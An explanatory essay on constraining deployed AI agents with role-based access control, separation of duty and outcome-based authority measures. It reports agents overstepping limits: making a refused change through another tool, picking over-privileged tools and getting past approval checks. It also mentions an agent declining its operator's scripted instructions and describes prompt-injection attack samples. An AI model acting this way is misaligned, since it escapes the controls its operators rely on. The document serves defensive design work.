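# Separation of powers and role-based access control as ways to limit a deployed AI agent

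## Two ways to limit power, and the agent they would limit

Role-based access control (RBAC) and the separation of powers both limit what the holder of a power can do with it. RBAC comes from computer security. An organisation attaches permissions to roles, such as support clerk or billing administrator, and people and programs get the permissions of the roles they hold. The separation of powers comes from constitutional thought, and requires that different bodies make, carry out and judge rules. Designers of AI agents now borrow from both. An agent here is a language model in a program that lets it act through tools. It typically serves one organisation and works across many of that organisation's tools and data stores.

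Suppose an online retailer uses an agent for customer support. The agent may read customer email, issue refunds and change payout details, meaning the bank account to which the retailer sends a customer's money. Each permission is reasonable, because the agent has to read email to answer it, some customers are owed refunds, and customers sometimes change banks. A thief posing as a customer writes that an order arrived broken and asks for the refund to go to a new bank account because the old one no longer works. The agent reads the message, enters the new account and sends the thief the refund, without exceeding its permissions at any step.

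The problem came from the combination of permissions. Without the payout permission, the refund would have gone to the real customer, and no money would have moved without the refund permission. A manager reviewing each permission separately would have had no reason to refuse it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents come to have authority to act, and lists limits on such combinations ("aggregation bounds") as one of the main gaps in existing designs.

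### How a request becomes a payment

The model in such an agent can act on the payment system only through the program around it. The program gives the model a description of each available tool, and the model produces a structured request, such as the name of the refund tool with an order number and an amount. The program carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses in choosing its next step. Each such request is called a tool call, whether it reads, changes or sends something outside the model.

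To carry out the call, the program presents a credential that the payment service will accept, such as a secret key. The retailer, not the customer, supplied that key. A single refund therefore involves at least four parties: the person who asked for it, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the key and the service that pays. The service can check that the key is valid, but the key doesn't show whether the person behind the request had any right to the money. Surapani and colleagues therefore think the useful question is whose authority a call exercises, and for what task. They connect the failure to an old problem in computer security, the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

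Security engineers call the holder of authority a principal. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial whose vocabulary the field still largely uses, defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so as "the unit of accountability". A principal can be a person, an agent or another program, if it holds authority and others can attribute the use of that authority to it. The retailer's finance clerk and the agent are both principals. The thief has no authority over the customer's account, but gets the effect of having it by writing an email.

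An agent that handles an inbox needs permission to read it, but the messages can also steer the agent. Prompt injection is text, placed in material the agent reads, that the agent follows as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way round authorisation as well as a weakness of the model, because text with no authority of its own can lead the agent to use the authority of the person it serves. Some of these messages are crude. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark of profit-seeking attacks on customer-service agents, includes a sample in which the writer poses as a marketplace's trust and safety team and demands the release of a buyer's funds. In another, the writer appoints the agent headquarters administrator and orders $3,000 off every car in stock.

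Other attacks would pass for ordinary business email. The test emails for *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) had to contain at least 80 words with real business context, and each attack had to match a harmless email in tone and structure and come within 15 words of its length. A filter that looks for suspicious wording has little to detect in such emails. A retailer also cannot tell its agent to ignore emailed requests, because handling them is the agent's job.

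Money can also go to the wrong person when no thief is involved. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes six tasks from the support desk of an e-commerce company. In one, two customer accounts look alike and the agent has to act on the right one. In another, the customer writes on the support ticket that a staff member promised a full refund and a discount. An agent can fail the first task by mixing up the accounts and the second by believing the customer too readily, and in a live system the company would lose money either way. This is a reason to define limits by outcome, meaning a result in the world such as a payment made or a file deleted, however it comes about.

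### What a principal may touch

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which principals may do what to which resources. Its basic unit is the permission, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file rather than writing to it. For an agent, a permission usually allows the use of one tool, perhaps only with certain arguments.

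A role is a named job that carries a set of permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's paper predates RBAC, but its airline example already contains the idea. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for people whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his flights. An airline with RBAC would define the permissions for each job once, then assign each new employee one of the two roles.

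An attribute is a fact about the requester, the resource, the action or the circumstances, such as the amount of a refund or the age of an order. Under attribute-based access control (ABAC), a program decides whether to allow each request by applying rules to these facts. A retailer can then allow refunds under $100 on orders less than a month old without creating a new role, which helps keep roles from multiplying, a problem engineers call role explosion.

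With language models, "role" has a second meaning that is easily confused with the first. An operator can tell the model in its instructions that it is a junior support agent with a certain refund limit. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of role, which shapes behaviour, from both what the agent is technically able to do and what it has authority to do. A research agent might be able to compose a valid request to a stockbroker but have no authority to place an order. On this account, the instructions may usefully steer the model, but they are not an enforced boundary.

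*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a transcript in which a support agent took on a role called "Tier 1 Support" and met a customer who wanted a refund on an $899 plan. The agent noted that this exceeded its $500 refund authority and opened a ticket for a billing administrator. In the same reply, it refused to follow the role's script for talking customers out of refunds, because the wording looked to it like a prompt injection. The refusal may be understandable, but if the $500 limit had existed only in the same instructions, it too would have depended on the model's judgement about which lines to obey. The program that carries out the tool call should therefore enforce such limits.

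Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles matter most for what that program should do. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also reduces the number of programs to audit after a misuse. Complete mediation means that every access to every object should be checked for authority. It depends on reliably identifying the source of each request, and it makes saved results of earlier checks suspect, since authority may have changed. For an agent, this means checking authority at each tool call rather than once at the start, when the agent receives its credentials.

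Neither least privilege nor complete mediation would protect the retailer. Least privilege limits an agent to the permissions its job requires, and this job requires all three. A stricter version would grant permissions ticket by ticket and withhold the payout tool for a plain refund request, but the thief's email also asked for something that needs that tool. Complete mediation would check each of the agent's calls, but the agent would pass every check, because each check covers only a single call that the agent has permission to make.

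Limits on resources can fail in a similar way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) considers policies that list the files, network destinations and credentials an agent may use. If such a policy approves a supplier's address, it allows the agent to connect there to place an order, even one above its spending limit. A rule about amounts would catch that order. A rule that catches a thief asking for an ordinary sum is much harder to write, so a retailer might reasonably want someone else to check such requests before the money is sent.

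### Whose agreement an act needs

Constitutional writers had long worried about officials who hold too much power at once. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu observed that everyone with power is apt to abuse it, and concluded that "power should be a check to power". In Book XI, chapter 6, on the constitution of England, he distinguished the powers of making laws, executing public resolutions and judging individual cases. He warned that a monarch or senate that both makes and executes the laws may make tyrannical ones in order to execute them tyrannically. If the judge is also the legislator, the subject's life and liberty are exposed to arbitrary control, and a judge with executive power might behave with violence and oppression.

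Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, argues that these justifications are mostly tautologies, and offers a better one. Waldron values the separation partly for the integrity of each function, but above all for the sequence it imposes. Before a government does anything to a particular person, a legislature must have made a general rule, and a court must have found that the person's conduct falls under it. The refund desk has a modest version of this sequence, in which someone writes the refund policy before the thief's email arrives and the agent then applies it. An agent that could edit the policy to suit a particular email would be both making the rule and carrying it out.

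Checks and balances differ from separation of powers, although the two often appear together. Waldron describes checks and balances as a requirement that one body ordinarily concur in another's actions, which allows it to check or veto them. Montesquieu's scheme contains both. The executive can veto legislation but cannot otherwise take part in making it. The judges are an example of separation without checks. Vile (1998) points out in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* that they are independent but have no power over the other branches.

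Montesquieu distinguishes the power of resolving (to ordain something, or to amend what others have ordained) from the power of rejecting (to annul what others have resolved). A finance clerk who can refuse the agent's refunds but cannot issue any has only the power of rejecting. If the clerk could also pay out money alone, the thief would have another target.

In *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, another chapter of the same 1998 book, Vile judges that the separation of functions, standing alone, uniformly failed to support an effective and stable political system, and that constitution-makers therefore combined it with ideas such as checks and balances. James Madison gave the most famous defence of this combination in *The Federalist 47* (1788), answering critics who objected that the proposed United States Constitution mixed the three branches. He agreed that the accumulation of all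 three powers in the same hands was the very definition of tyranny, but replied that the critics had misread Montesquieu, who did not mean to deny the branches any "partial agency" in one another's acts. On Madison's reading, liberty is lost when whoever holds the whole power of one department also exercises the whole power of another. The British king, for example, could refuse any law but could not make one alone. Madison then examined the constitutions of eleven American states and found that none had kept the branches absolutely separate, although several declared them forever so.

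At least one recent agent design makes the borrowing explicit. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), agents may diagnose and propose, and a separate policy authority evaluates their proposals. Human staff draft the rules, two people must sign them, and the agents have no write access to the place where the rules are stored. A hijacked agent therefore cannot change the rules that apply to it. It could still report false facts, and the policy authority would then reach a wrong verdict by applying a sound rule to a false description. To address this, the design has components other than the agent confirm the decisive facts. The retailer would need something similar. If its refund policy requires the customer to confirm a new bank account, and only the agent reports whether that happened, the thief needs only to convince the agent that the customer confirmed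 it.

### Separation of duty

Madison thought that dividing power was useful outside government too. *The Federalist 51* (1788) is mainly about the means and motives officials need to resist one another, which raises the question of whether an agent and its overseers have anything comparable. But Madison also remarks in passing that people use rival interests to make up for the lack of better motives throughout human affairs, "private as well as public". He thought lesser offices show this best, because their designers constantly aim to arrange them so that each can check the other. Similarly, a firm may require two signatures on a cheque.

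Computer security developed the idea independently. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, holds that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. They mention bank safe-deposit boxes, and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. Once different people, organisations or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the protection. The retailer worries about both an accident involving the lookalike account and deception by the thief's email.

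However, a single program can hold both keys, which meets the letter of the principle but adds very little protection. Separation of duty is stricter because it requires at least two principals for a sensitive task. The computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson brought the rule from bookkeeping into computer security in a 1987 paper that compared military with commercial practice. They argued that the military worried most about the disclosure of secrets, while businesses worried about fraud and error in their records. Businesses had long addressed this by splitting each transaction among employees. One orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises the payment, so a false purchase should come to light unless they conspire. In October 1987, four professional and government bodies sponsored a workshop in response to the paper, and its proceedings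 appear in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

Access control starts from the question of what a principal may touch, while divided government starts from the question of whose agreement an act needs. A design can use both, and sometimes limiting access is a way to require agreement. Saltzer and Schroeder's airline might withhold the passenger list from its reservation agents so that a police request for it has to go to the right level of management. Similarly, the support agent with the $500 limit needed a billing administrator for anything outside its role. The retailer could leave all three permissions in place and add a rule that a change of payout details takes effect only after a clerk has confirmed it with the customer, using contact details that were on file before the email came.

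Designers still have to decide which acts a clerk must confirm, since a clerk who had to confirm everything would be doing the agent's work. *AuthorityLens* (2026) suggests starting with an outcome, such as money reaching a new bank account, and asking which principals could bring it about alone and which could do so only together with others.

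## Listing what the agent can bring about alone

An agent can often reach the same result by several routes, so removing one dangerous tool doesn't prevent that result if another route stays open. Suppose a retailer removes the tool its support agent uses to change payout details. The agent can still edit a spreadsheet of customer details, which an import program copies into the payment system every night, so a thief's account number would still reach the payment system a few hours later. If the retailer starts from the outcome, a changed payout account, rather than from the agent's tools, someone has to look for every way it could happen and has a fair chance of noticing the spreadsheet.

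### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions cover the actions a program may perform on things it can access directly. Authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice is willing to send Bob copies, he has authority to read the file without having permission. A table of permissions doesn't show his authority, because it also depends on Alice's behaviour. Miller and Shapiro saw an enormous difference between permission and authority, and thought it unclear which one Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege was about. The retailer's agent has no permission to change a payout account, but it has the authority to do so through its spreadsheet.

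A list of tools can also be too coarse. *TraceGrant* (2026), a security framework for agents that use network services, points out that an attacker who controls the arguments of a tool call can change its effect without changing the tool. A $20 refund and a $2,000 refund would be the same entry on a list of tools, but the retailer would surely want to treat them differently.

Agents take leftover routes even when no attacker is involved. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. Access checks were inside individual tools, so a change that one tool refused could still be made through another. In one set of five runs, the model made the forbidden change by the other route every time, including four times after a refusal.

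Agents also tend to choose more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a benchmark in which a weaker tool is always enough for the task. Mainstream agents still commonly picked the stronger one, and did so more often after the weaker tool had failed temporarily. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on all 544 of the benchmark's scenarios to see whether labelling each tool with its privilege level would help. The labels cut unnecessary choices of the stronger tool by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. On most models, though, the labels mainly led the agent to try the ordinary tools first, and it then escalated as before. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege, but even the best-performing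 model and setting completed only 51.1% of scenarios without a risky tool, up from 18.8%. A retailer should therefore expect its agent to find the spreadsheet eventually.

### Drawing up the list

Safety engineers in aviation and other high-risk fields use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to decide which outcomes to list. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents. The designer first identifies everyone the agent affects and what each of them values, and turns each value into a possible loss. The designer then asks which system behaviours could lead to that loss, and which losses are serious enough to prevent. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes the same starting point, followed by a model of everything that exercises control, which may include people, teams, programs and language-model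 agents.

Doshi and colleagues illustrate the method with a calendar agent that can list events, update them and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. With the user's agreement, the agent moves the meeting, but its email to the user's coworkers reveals the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and each tool worked as intended. As in the retailer's case, the loss came from the combination. Here, private information passed from one tool to another. Doshi and colleagues also argue that narrow agents are easier to secure than general-purpose ones, for which it is hard to say precisely what must not happen.

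A support agent is narrow enough. Its customers value their privacy and want their money to reach them. The retailer values its money and its records, and wants to be able to find out afterwards what the agent did. Turning these values into losses might give ten outcomes to control:

1. reading a customer's record
2. reading a record from another region
3. exporting records in bulk
4. emailing an outside address
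5. refunding up to $50
6. refunding more than $50
7. changing a payout account
8. deleting an order
9. altering the agent's own policy
10. editing the agent's log

Some of these actions are part of the agent's job and belong on the list because they can also do harm. Changing the policy deserves particular care because an agent that can rewrite its own limits may be able to give itself permission to do everything else on the list. An agent that can edit its log can hide what it did.

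Each outcome also needs a test for whether it has happened. *AuthorityLens*, the outcome-based framework for measuring authority, includes such a test for every outcome it uses. Replacing a password or key, for example, counts only once the new one works and the old one doesn't. Similarly, the retailer could count a payout account as changed once the payment service would send the next refund to the new account, but not while the request is waiting in a clerk's queue.

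### Three measures of authority

*AuthorityLens* looks for the minimal coalitions behind each outcome. A minimal coalition is a group of principals that can bring about the outcome but could not if any member were removed. If the agent can change a payout account by itself, it is a minimal coalition of one. If the change also needs a clerk's confirmation, the agent and the clerk form a minimal coalition of two. Adding a manager whose involvement isn't needed would give a group that can still make the change but is no longer minimal. An outcome may have several minimal coalitions, or none if nobody can bring it about.

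The number of principals needed to make a change can vary while a system is running, for instance when an agent starts other agents to help it. *AuthorityLens* therefore checks every situation the settings allow and takes the smallest coalition found in any of them. If the agent needs a clerk to make a change by day but can make it alone at night, the change counts as needing only one principal.

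Three measures follow from these coalitions. System Authority is the share of listed outcomes that the system can reach at all:

*v* = *r* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of outcomes on the list and *r* is the number that at least one coalition can bring about. Authority Separation is the average size of the smallest coalition, taken over the reachable outcomes only:

*m̄* = (sum of *m*(*x*) over the *r* reachable outcomes) / *r*

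where *m*(*x*) is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome *x*. A value of 1 means that some principal can bring about each reachable outcome alone. Finally, Principal Authority measures how much a particular principal *p* can do:

*a*(*p*) = (sum of 1 / *d*(*p*, *x*) over all *n* outcomes) / *n*

where *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for *x* that includes *p*. A principal gets 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other principal, 1/3 if it needs two, and nothing if no minimal coalition includes it.

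These scores do not add up to a fixed total. Suppose that A can bring about an outcome alone and that B and C can bring it about together. *AuthorityLens* gives A a score of 1 and B and C a half each. The Shapley value, a standard measure of voting power that divides a single unit among the players, would give A two thirds and the others a sixth each. The undivided score makes more sense for security because A can do just as much damage alone whether or not B and C can also bring about the outcome together.

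### Three designs for the support agent

The table applies the measures to three ways of setting up the retailer's agent. A broad role allows the agent every outcome. A narrowed role allows only the five outcomes that its daily work seems to require. The divided design bars the agent only from altering its policy and editing its log, but five of the remaining eight outcomes require the agreement of another principal, called a checker. The checker in this design can only approve or refuse.

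| Outcome | Broad role | Narrowed role | Divided design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's record | Agent alone | Agent alone | Agent alone |
| Read another region's record | Agent alone | Barred | Agent and checker |
| Export records in bulk | Agent alone | Barred | Agent and checker |
| Email an outside address | Agent alone | Agent alone | Agent alone |
| Refund up to $50 | Agent alone | Agent alone | Agent alone |
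| Refund more than $50 | Agent alone | Agent alone | Agent and checker |
| Change a payout account | Agent alone | Agent alone | Agent and checker |
| Delete an order | Agent alone | Barred | Agent and checker |
| Alter its own policy | Agent alone | Barred | Barred |
| Edit its log | Agent alone | Barred | Barred |
| **System Authority** | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Authority Separation** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.625 |
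| **Agent's Principal Authority** | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

In the divided design, the system can bring about eight of the ten outcomes, so System Authority is 0.8. Three of the eight need one principal and five need two, an average of 1.625 principals per outcome (13/8). The agent scores 1 for each of the three outcomes it can bring about alone and 0.5 for each of the five it shares, for a total of 5.5 out of 10.

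The narrowed role has the lowest System Authority and gives the agent the lowest score, but it would not stop the thief, because the agent can still change the payout account and send the refund without anyone's agreement. Under the divided design, the agent can do slightly more overall, but the thief's new account cannot be used until the checker agrees to it. The divided design is therefore the better choice, though someone comparing the designs by System Authority alone would choose the narrowed role.

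The table also shows a gap in all three designs. The agent may read a customer's record and email an outside address, so it can send the record to a stranger. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for controlling authority that agents pass to one another, includes a proof that if an agent has permission to send data to a destination outsiders can observe, a monitor that ignores the data's content and quantity cannot prevent a leak there. The retailer should therefore add an eleventh outcome, in which a customer's record reaches somebody else. The agent can bring this about alone even under the divided design.

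### Thirteen configurations of real agents

*AuthorityLens* applies the measures to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. The researchers compiled 599 outcomes, such as reading a protected file, deploying software, moving money between database records and cancelling a calendar event. They examined 13 configurations, or combinations of settings a user can choose. For each outcome, they ran the operation in a controlled environment to confirm that it was possible. They combined such tests with a study of each product's source code to work out who had to take part.

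| Configuration | One principal | Two | Three | Out of reach | System Authority | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
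| Gemini CLI, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
| Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.692 |
| Auto-edit with model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.672 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Yolo with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.993 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 |
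| Plan with model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.947 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 that were already possible. The larger change is that 279 of those 597, nearly half, no longer need a second principal. That principal is the user in Ask for approval mode and a reviewing model in Approve for me mode.

OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing ordinary files with the editing tool, but the agent can still edit them through the command line. It can therefore bring about the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in the ordinary Build mode, each with a single principal. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command line, and the number of reachable outcomes drops from 552 to 76.

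Gemini CLI's other modes differ in how often the user has to agree. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Default asks the user about each tool call, while Auto-edit approves edits automatically but still asks about commands and other tools with side effects. The same 552 outcomes are reachable in Default, Auto-edit and Yolo, but 473 of them need the user in Default, 382 in Auto-edit and seven in Yolo. A user can also switch on review by a second model, which makes no outcome unreachable but adds one principal to all except 11, which the agent completes before the review.

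The researchers found that an agent could avoid certain checks that Codex and OpenCode make on individual requests, and they reported the problems privately to both developers in September 2026. In Codex, the agent could then delete files in its own workspace without a reviewer, but a sandbox still kept it from deleting files elsewhere. OpenCode had no such sandbox, so the agent could also delete files outside its workspace without the user. Before counting the user as a required participant, a designer therefore has to consider what happens if a request gets past the check.

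### Copying authority and dividing it

Suppose the retailer adds a second agent to handle refunds. If the new agent can also issue large refunds by itself, a thief can target either agent. If every large refund needs both agents, the thief has to get past both. *AuthorityLens* calls the first arrangement authority replication and the second authority separation. Under replication, the original agent's score for the outcome stays at 1 and the new agent also scores 1. Under separation, the original agent's score falls to a half, because it can no longer issue a large refund without the other.

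Sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts, tend to have the same authority as that agent. In Codex, an eligible sub-agent takes over the permissions and approval settings of the agent that started it and has the same Principal Authority, which is 0.764 in the two modes with approval and 1.000 in Full Access. OpenCode's Explore sub-agent, which is meant for looking through code, can bring about all 537 outcomes alone. In OpenCode's Plan mode, the main agent may not use the editing tool, but it can start a sub-agent that may. Gemini CLI's sub-agents vary more. Its Generalist has the same authority as the main agent wherever both have the command line, its Investigator can only read, and its help agent can bring about none of the 599 outcomes.

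Li and colleagues found the same inheritance in separate tests on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all 45 runs, across every tested combination of product and permission mode, a sub-agent could write outside its workspace if and only if its parent could.

A helper that inherits its parent's permissions can start work without anyone deciding what it needs, but a subtask usually needs far fewer permissions than the parent has. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a summarising agent, which should not inherit the power to write. According to *DelegateGuard*, a subtask also often keeps its excess authority for too long. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether teams of agents preserve what a user has authorised, describes how a sub-agent can learn its task without learning what the user has forbidden. The retailer's main agent might know not to contact a particular customer,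 but ask a helper to email everyone on the list without mentioning the restriction.

The usual remedy is to narrow authority each time one agent hands work to another, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. It also warns that sub-agents may keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. *Metis* (2026), a system that controls the tools of software agents, narrows authority by giving a sub-agent only the tools that its parent can see and that both the sub-agent's own profile and the particular request allow, minus any that the profile forbids. A sub-agent that summarises records could then receive the tool for reading them but not the one for issuing refunds. However, if nobody has written one of the lists of allowed tools, *Metis* does not apply that limit.

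Such a helper holds a copy of only part of the main agent's authority. It can do less harm than a helper with all of that authority, but the main agent can still do everything it could before. To limit the main agent, the retailer has to make some of its actions depend on someone else's contribution. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that can extend themselves, includes an arrangement in which one agent builds a program but cannot run it, and another runs the program but cannot change it.

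Even then, the first participant must not control the second. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that separation turns into self-approval where agents can approve one another's requests. If the retailer's agent could start a sub-agent and use it to check payout changes, two principals would take part in each change, but the main agent would control both.

A checker may also have the authority to act, not just to approve or refuse what the agent does. The reviewing model in Codex's "Approve for me" mode can bring about 134 of the 599 outcomes without the main agent. Most of these involve reading, but some change the state of the system, because the reviewer's read-only setting restricts only its access to files. The table of outcomes that the agent can bring about alone should therefore also include the checker's.

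### What the scores leave out

*AuthorityLens* gives every outcome equal weight for comparison, without claiming that all outcomes are equally harmful. Reading one customer's record therefore counts as much as changing a payout account, which is why the agent scored slightly higher in the divided design (0.55) than in the narrowed role (0.5). If a payout change counts five times as much as each other outcome, the agent scores 0.54 in the divided design and 0.64 in the narrowed role. The agent scores higher in the narrowed role whenever a payout change counts more than twice as much as each other outcome. *AuthorityLens* allows different weights, and a retailer that has a view about which losses would hurt most should probably use them.

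The measures also give a checker full credit no matter how carefully it checks. Codex scores 1.467 whether a person or a model gives the approval, and a checker that approves almost everything adds as much to the score as a diligent one. *AuthorityLens* doesn't count fixed programs as checkers at all. It treats their rules as part of the configuration, because they involve no decision that could be attributed to a person or model. If the retailer used a fixed program to check bulk exports and reads from other regions, and a clerk for the other three shared outcomes, Authority Separation would fall from 1.625 to 1.375. That may understate the protection, since a program with a well-chosen rule could stop an improper export more reliably than a tired clerk.

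The scores measure what is possible under particular versions of the software, not how likely it is. They also depend on finding every route. A missed route can only add ways to bring something about, so the true System Authority may be higher than the measured figure but not lower. For an outcome already known to be reachable, the true number of principals needed may be lower than measured but not higher. The average number across all outcomes could rise or fall, since a newly discovered outcome might need several principals.

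The divided design may already have such a route. Suppose the $50 limit applies to each refund separately and the agent can issue any number of refunds. It can then refund $500 on a single order in ten payments without any checker seeing them. Because the agent can make large refunds alone, Authority Separation is actually 1.5 and the agent's own score is 0.6, even though the retailer's settings still require a second principal for every refund above $50.

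## Granting permissions by role

Once the retailer knows which outcomes its agent can bring about, it has to choose permissions that a program can enforce. Many large organisations already do this for their staff by assigning roles. According to NIST, the US standards institute, most users in enterprises of 500 or more employees were using role-based access control (RBAC) by 2010. Roles work well for people whose jobs change slowly, but much less well for a support agent that may go from a lost parcel to a disputed payment within minutes.

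### The formal model

Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) proposed RBAC because they thought many companies and civilian agencies relied too heavily on discretionary access control, in which the people who control a resource decide who else may use it. Under RBAC, the organisation makes that decision through the roles it defines. In *Role-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) developed the idea into a family of models. They distinguished roles, which join a set of users to a set of permissions, from user groups, which are typically just sets of users. Researchers combined the two lines of work in 2000. The result became a US national standard in 2004, and the current version is INCITS 359-2012.

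The model starts with a set of users (*U*), a set of roles (*R*) and a set of permissions (*P*). The support agent counts as a user. Two lists connect the sets. User assignment (*UA*) records which users hold which roles, and permission assignment (*PA*) records which roles carry which permissions. An organisation can add a role hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits every permission of the roles below it. A user *u* then has these permissions:

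perms(*u*) = { *p* : for some roles *r* ≥ *s*, (*u*, *r*) is in *UA* and (*s*, *p*) is in *PA* }

Here *r* ≥ *s* means that *r* is the same role as *s* or senior to it. Suppose the retailer makes "billing administrator" senior to "support clerk". Someone with the billing role can then change payout accounts, which that role allows directly, and answer customer email, which it inherits from the clerk role.

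A session is a period of work by one user. The user activates some or all of the roles they hold for that session, and only the active roles grant permissions. A clerk with both jobs could therefore spend the morning on email without being able to change anyone's bank details.

In the 1996 models, administrators maintain the two lists through administrative roles, which are separate from ordinary roles and have permissions for changing assignments. The support agent should hold no administrative role, for the same reason that it should not be able to alter its own policy.

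### What a bank got from roles

A reviewer can find the most the agent may do by looking up its roles in one list and their permissions in the other. Those limits hold whatever an email persuades the agent to attempt. The lookup is a good place to start, though it misses indirect routes such as the spreadsheet. O'Connor and Loomis (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control*, a study for NIST, list this visibility among RBAC's main advantages because it makes audits cheaper. They also found that new employees become productive sooner, since an administrator can assign a role instead of setting permissions one at a time.

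*The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) describes in unusual detail how Dresdner Bank, which had 50,659 employees, used roles to control access. Before 1990, administrators set each person's rights by hand in each application, which was slow and led to mistakes. The bank then built a system in which a role combined an official position, such as group manager, with a job function, such as financial analyst. Every night a program copied staff data from the human resources database, so people who left the bank lost their access automatically.

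The bank had 65 positions and 368 functions, which could have produced 23,920 roles. It used only about 1,300, because most combinations, such as a secretary who sits on the board, did not exist. NIST's *Role Engineering and RBAC Standards* cites that number as an example of how complex designing roles can be. But once the roles existed, the roughly 40,000 employees who used the system could share them, with an average of about 31 people per role.

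The bank's system also had gaps that matter for an agent. It could not express a limit on amounts, such as authority to sign contracts up to DM 100,000. It had no sessions either, so an employee who covered for a sick colleague held the rights of both jobs at once.

A third gap concerned consultants and freelancers. For permanent staff, the bank divided control of access among three groups. Human resources assigned people to roles, application administrators defined the access rights, and a central team linked roles to applications. Consultants and freelancers were not in the human resources database, so the central team created their accounts and gave them access to applications directly. Schaad and colleagues point out that this broke the bank's own controls. An AI agent is in much the same position, because it has no personnel record and the team that wants it working may also set its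 permissions.

Microsoft published guidance in July 2026 that keeps RBAC as a base for agents and tries to close this gap. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose, instead of using an existing service account. Roles should cover small tasks, such as drafting a ticket, rather than follow teams or organisation charts. The agent keeps a minimal role and receives further permissions only while a workflow needs them. Microsoft also advises checking an agent's combined permissions across all its roles, which would have caught the retailer's original problem.

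### How 24 roles become 48

Suppose the retailer follows this advice and wants the agent to have, on each ticket, only the permissions for that kind of ticket. It sells in three regions and keeps their records apart. It separates ordinary order data from payment data, allows refunds up to either $50 or $500, and treats open tickets differently from disputed ones. A role for every combination gives

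3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 roles.

If the retailer then decides to treat customers differently depending on whether they have confirmed their identity, it needs 48 roles. Each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number again, a problem known as role explosion.

Roles only add permissions, so nine small roles, one for each region, data class, refund limit and ticket state, would not be enough. Suppose one role allows the agent to read all European records and another allows it to read payment data. An agent with both can read payment data from every region, although the retailer meant to allow only European payment data. The retailer therefore needs a separate role for the pair. A hierarchy would save some repetition in the list of permissions, but each combination would still need its own role. Rules over attributes can state both conditions together, so they don't require a role for each combination.

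Dresdner Bank's roles could have multiplied in the same way, and to a far larger number, but most of the possible roles stayed empty. A human support clerk who works in one region with one refund limit might similarly need only a few of the retailer's 24 roles. The agent could need most of them in an afternoon, because any customer can write about anything. The retailer would also be maintaining all 24 roles for a single user, whereas one role at the bank saved the work of setting up 31 people.

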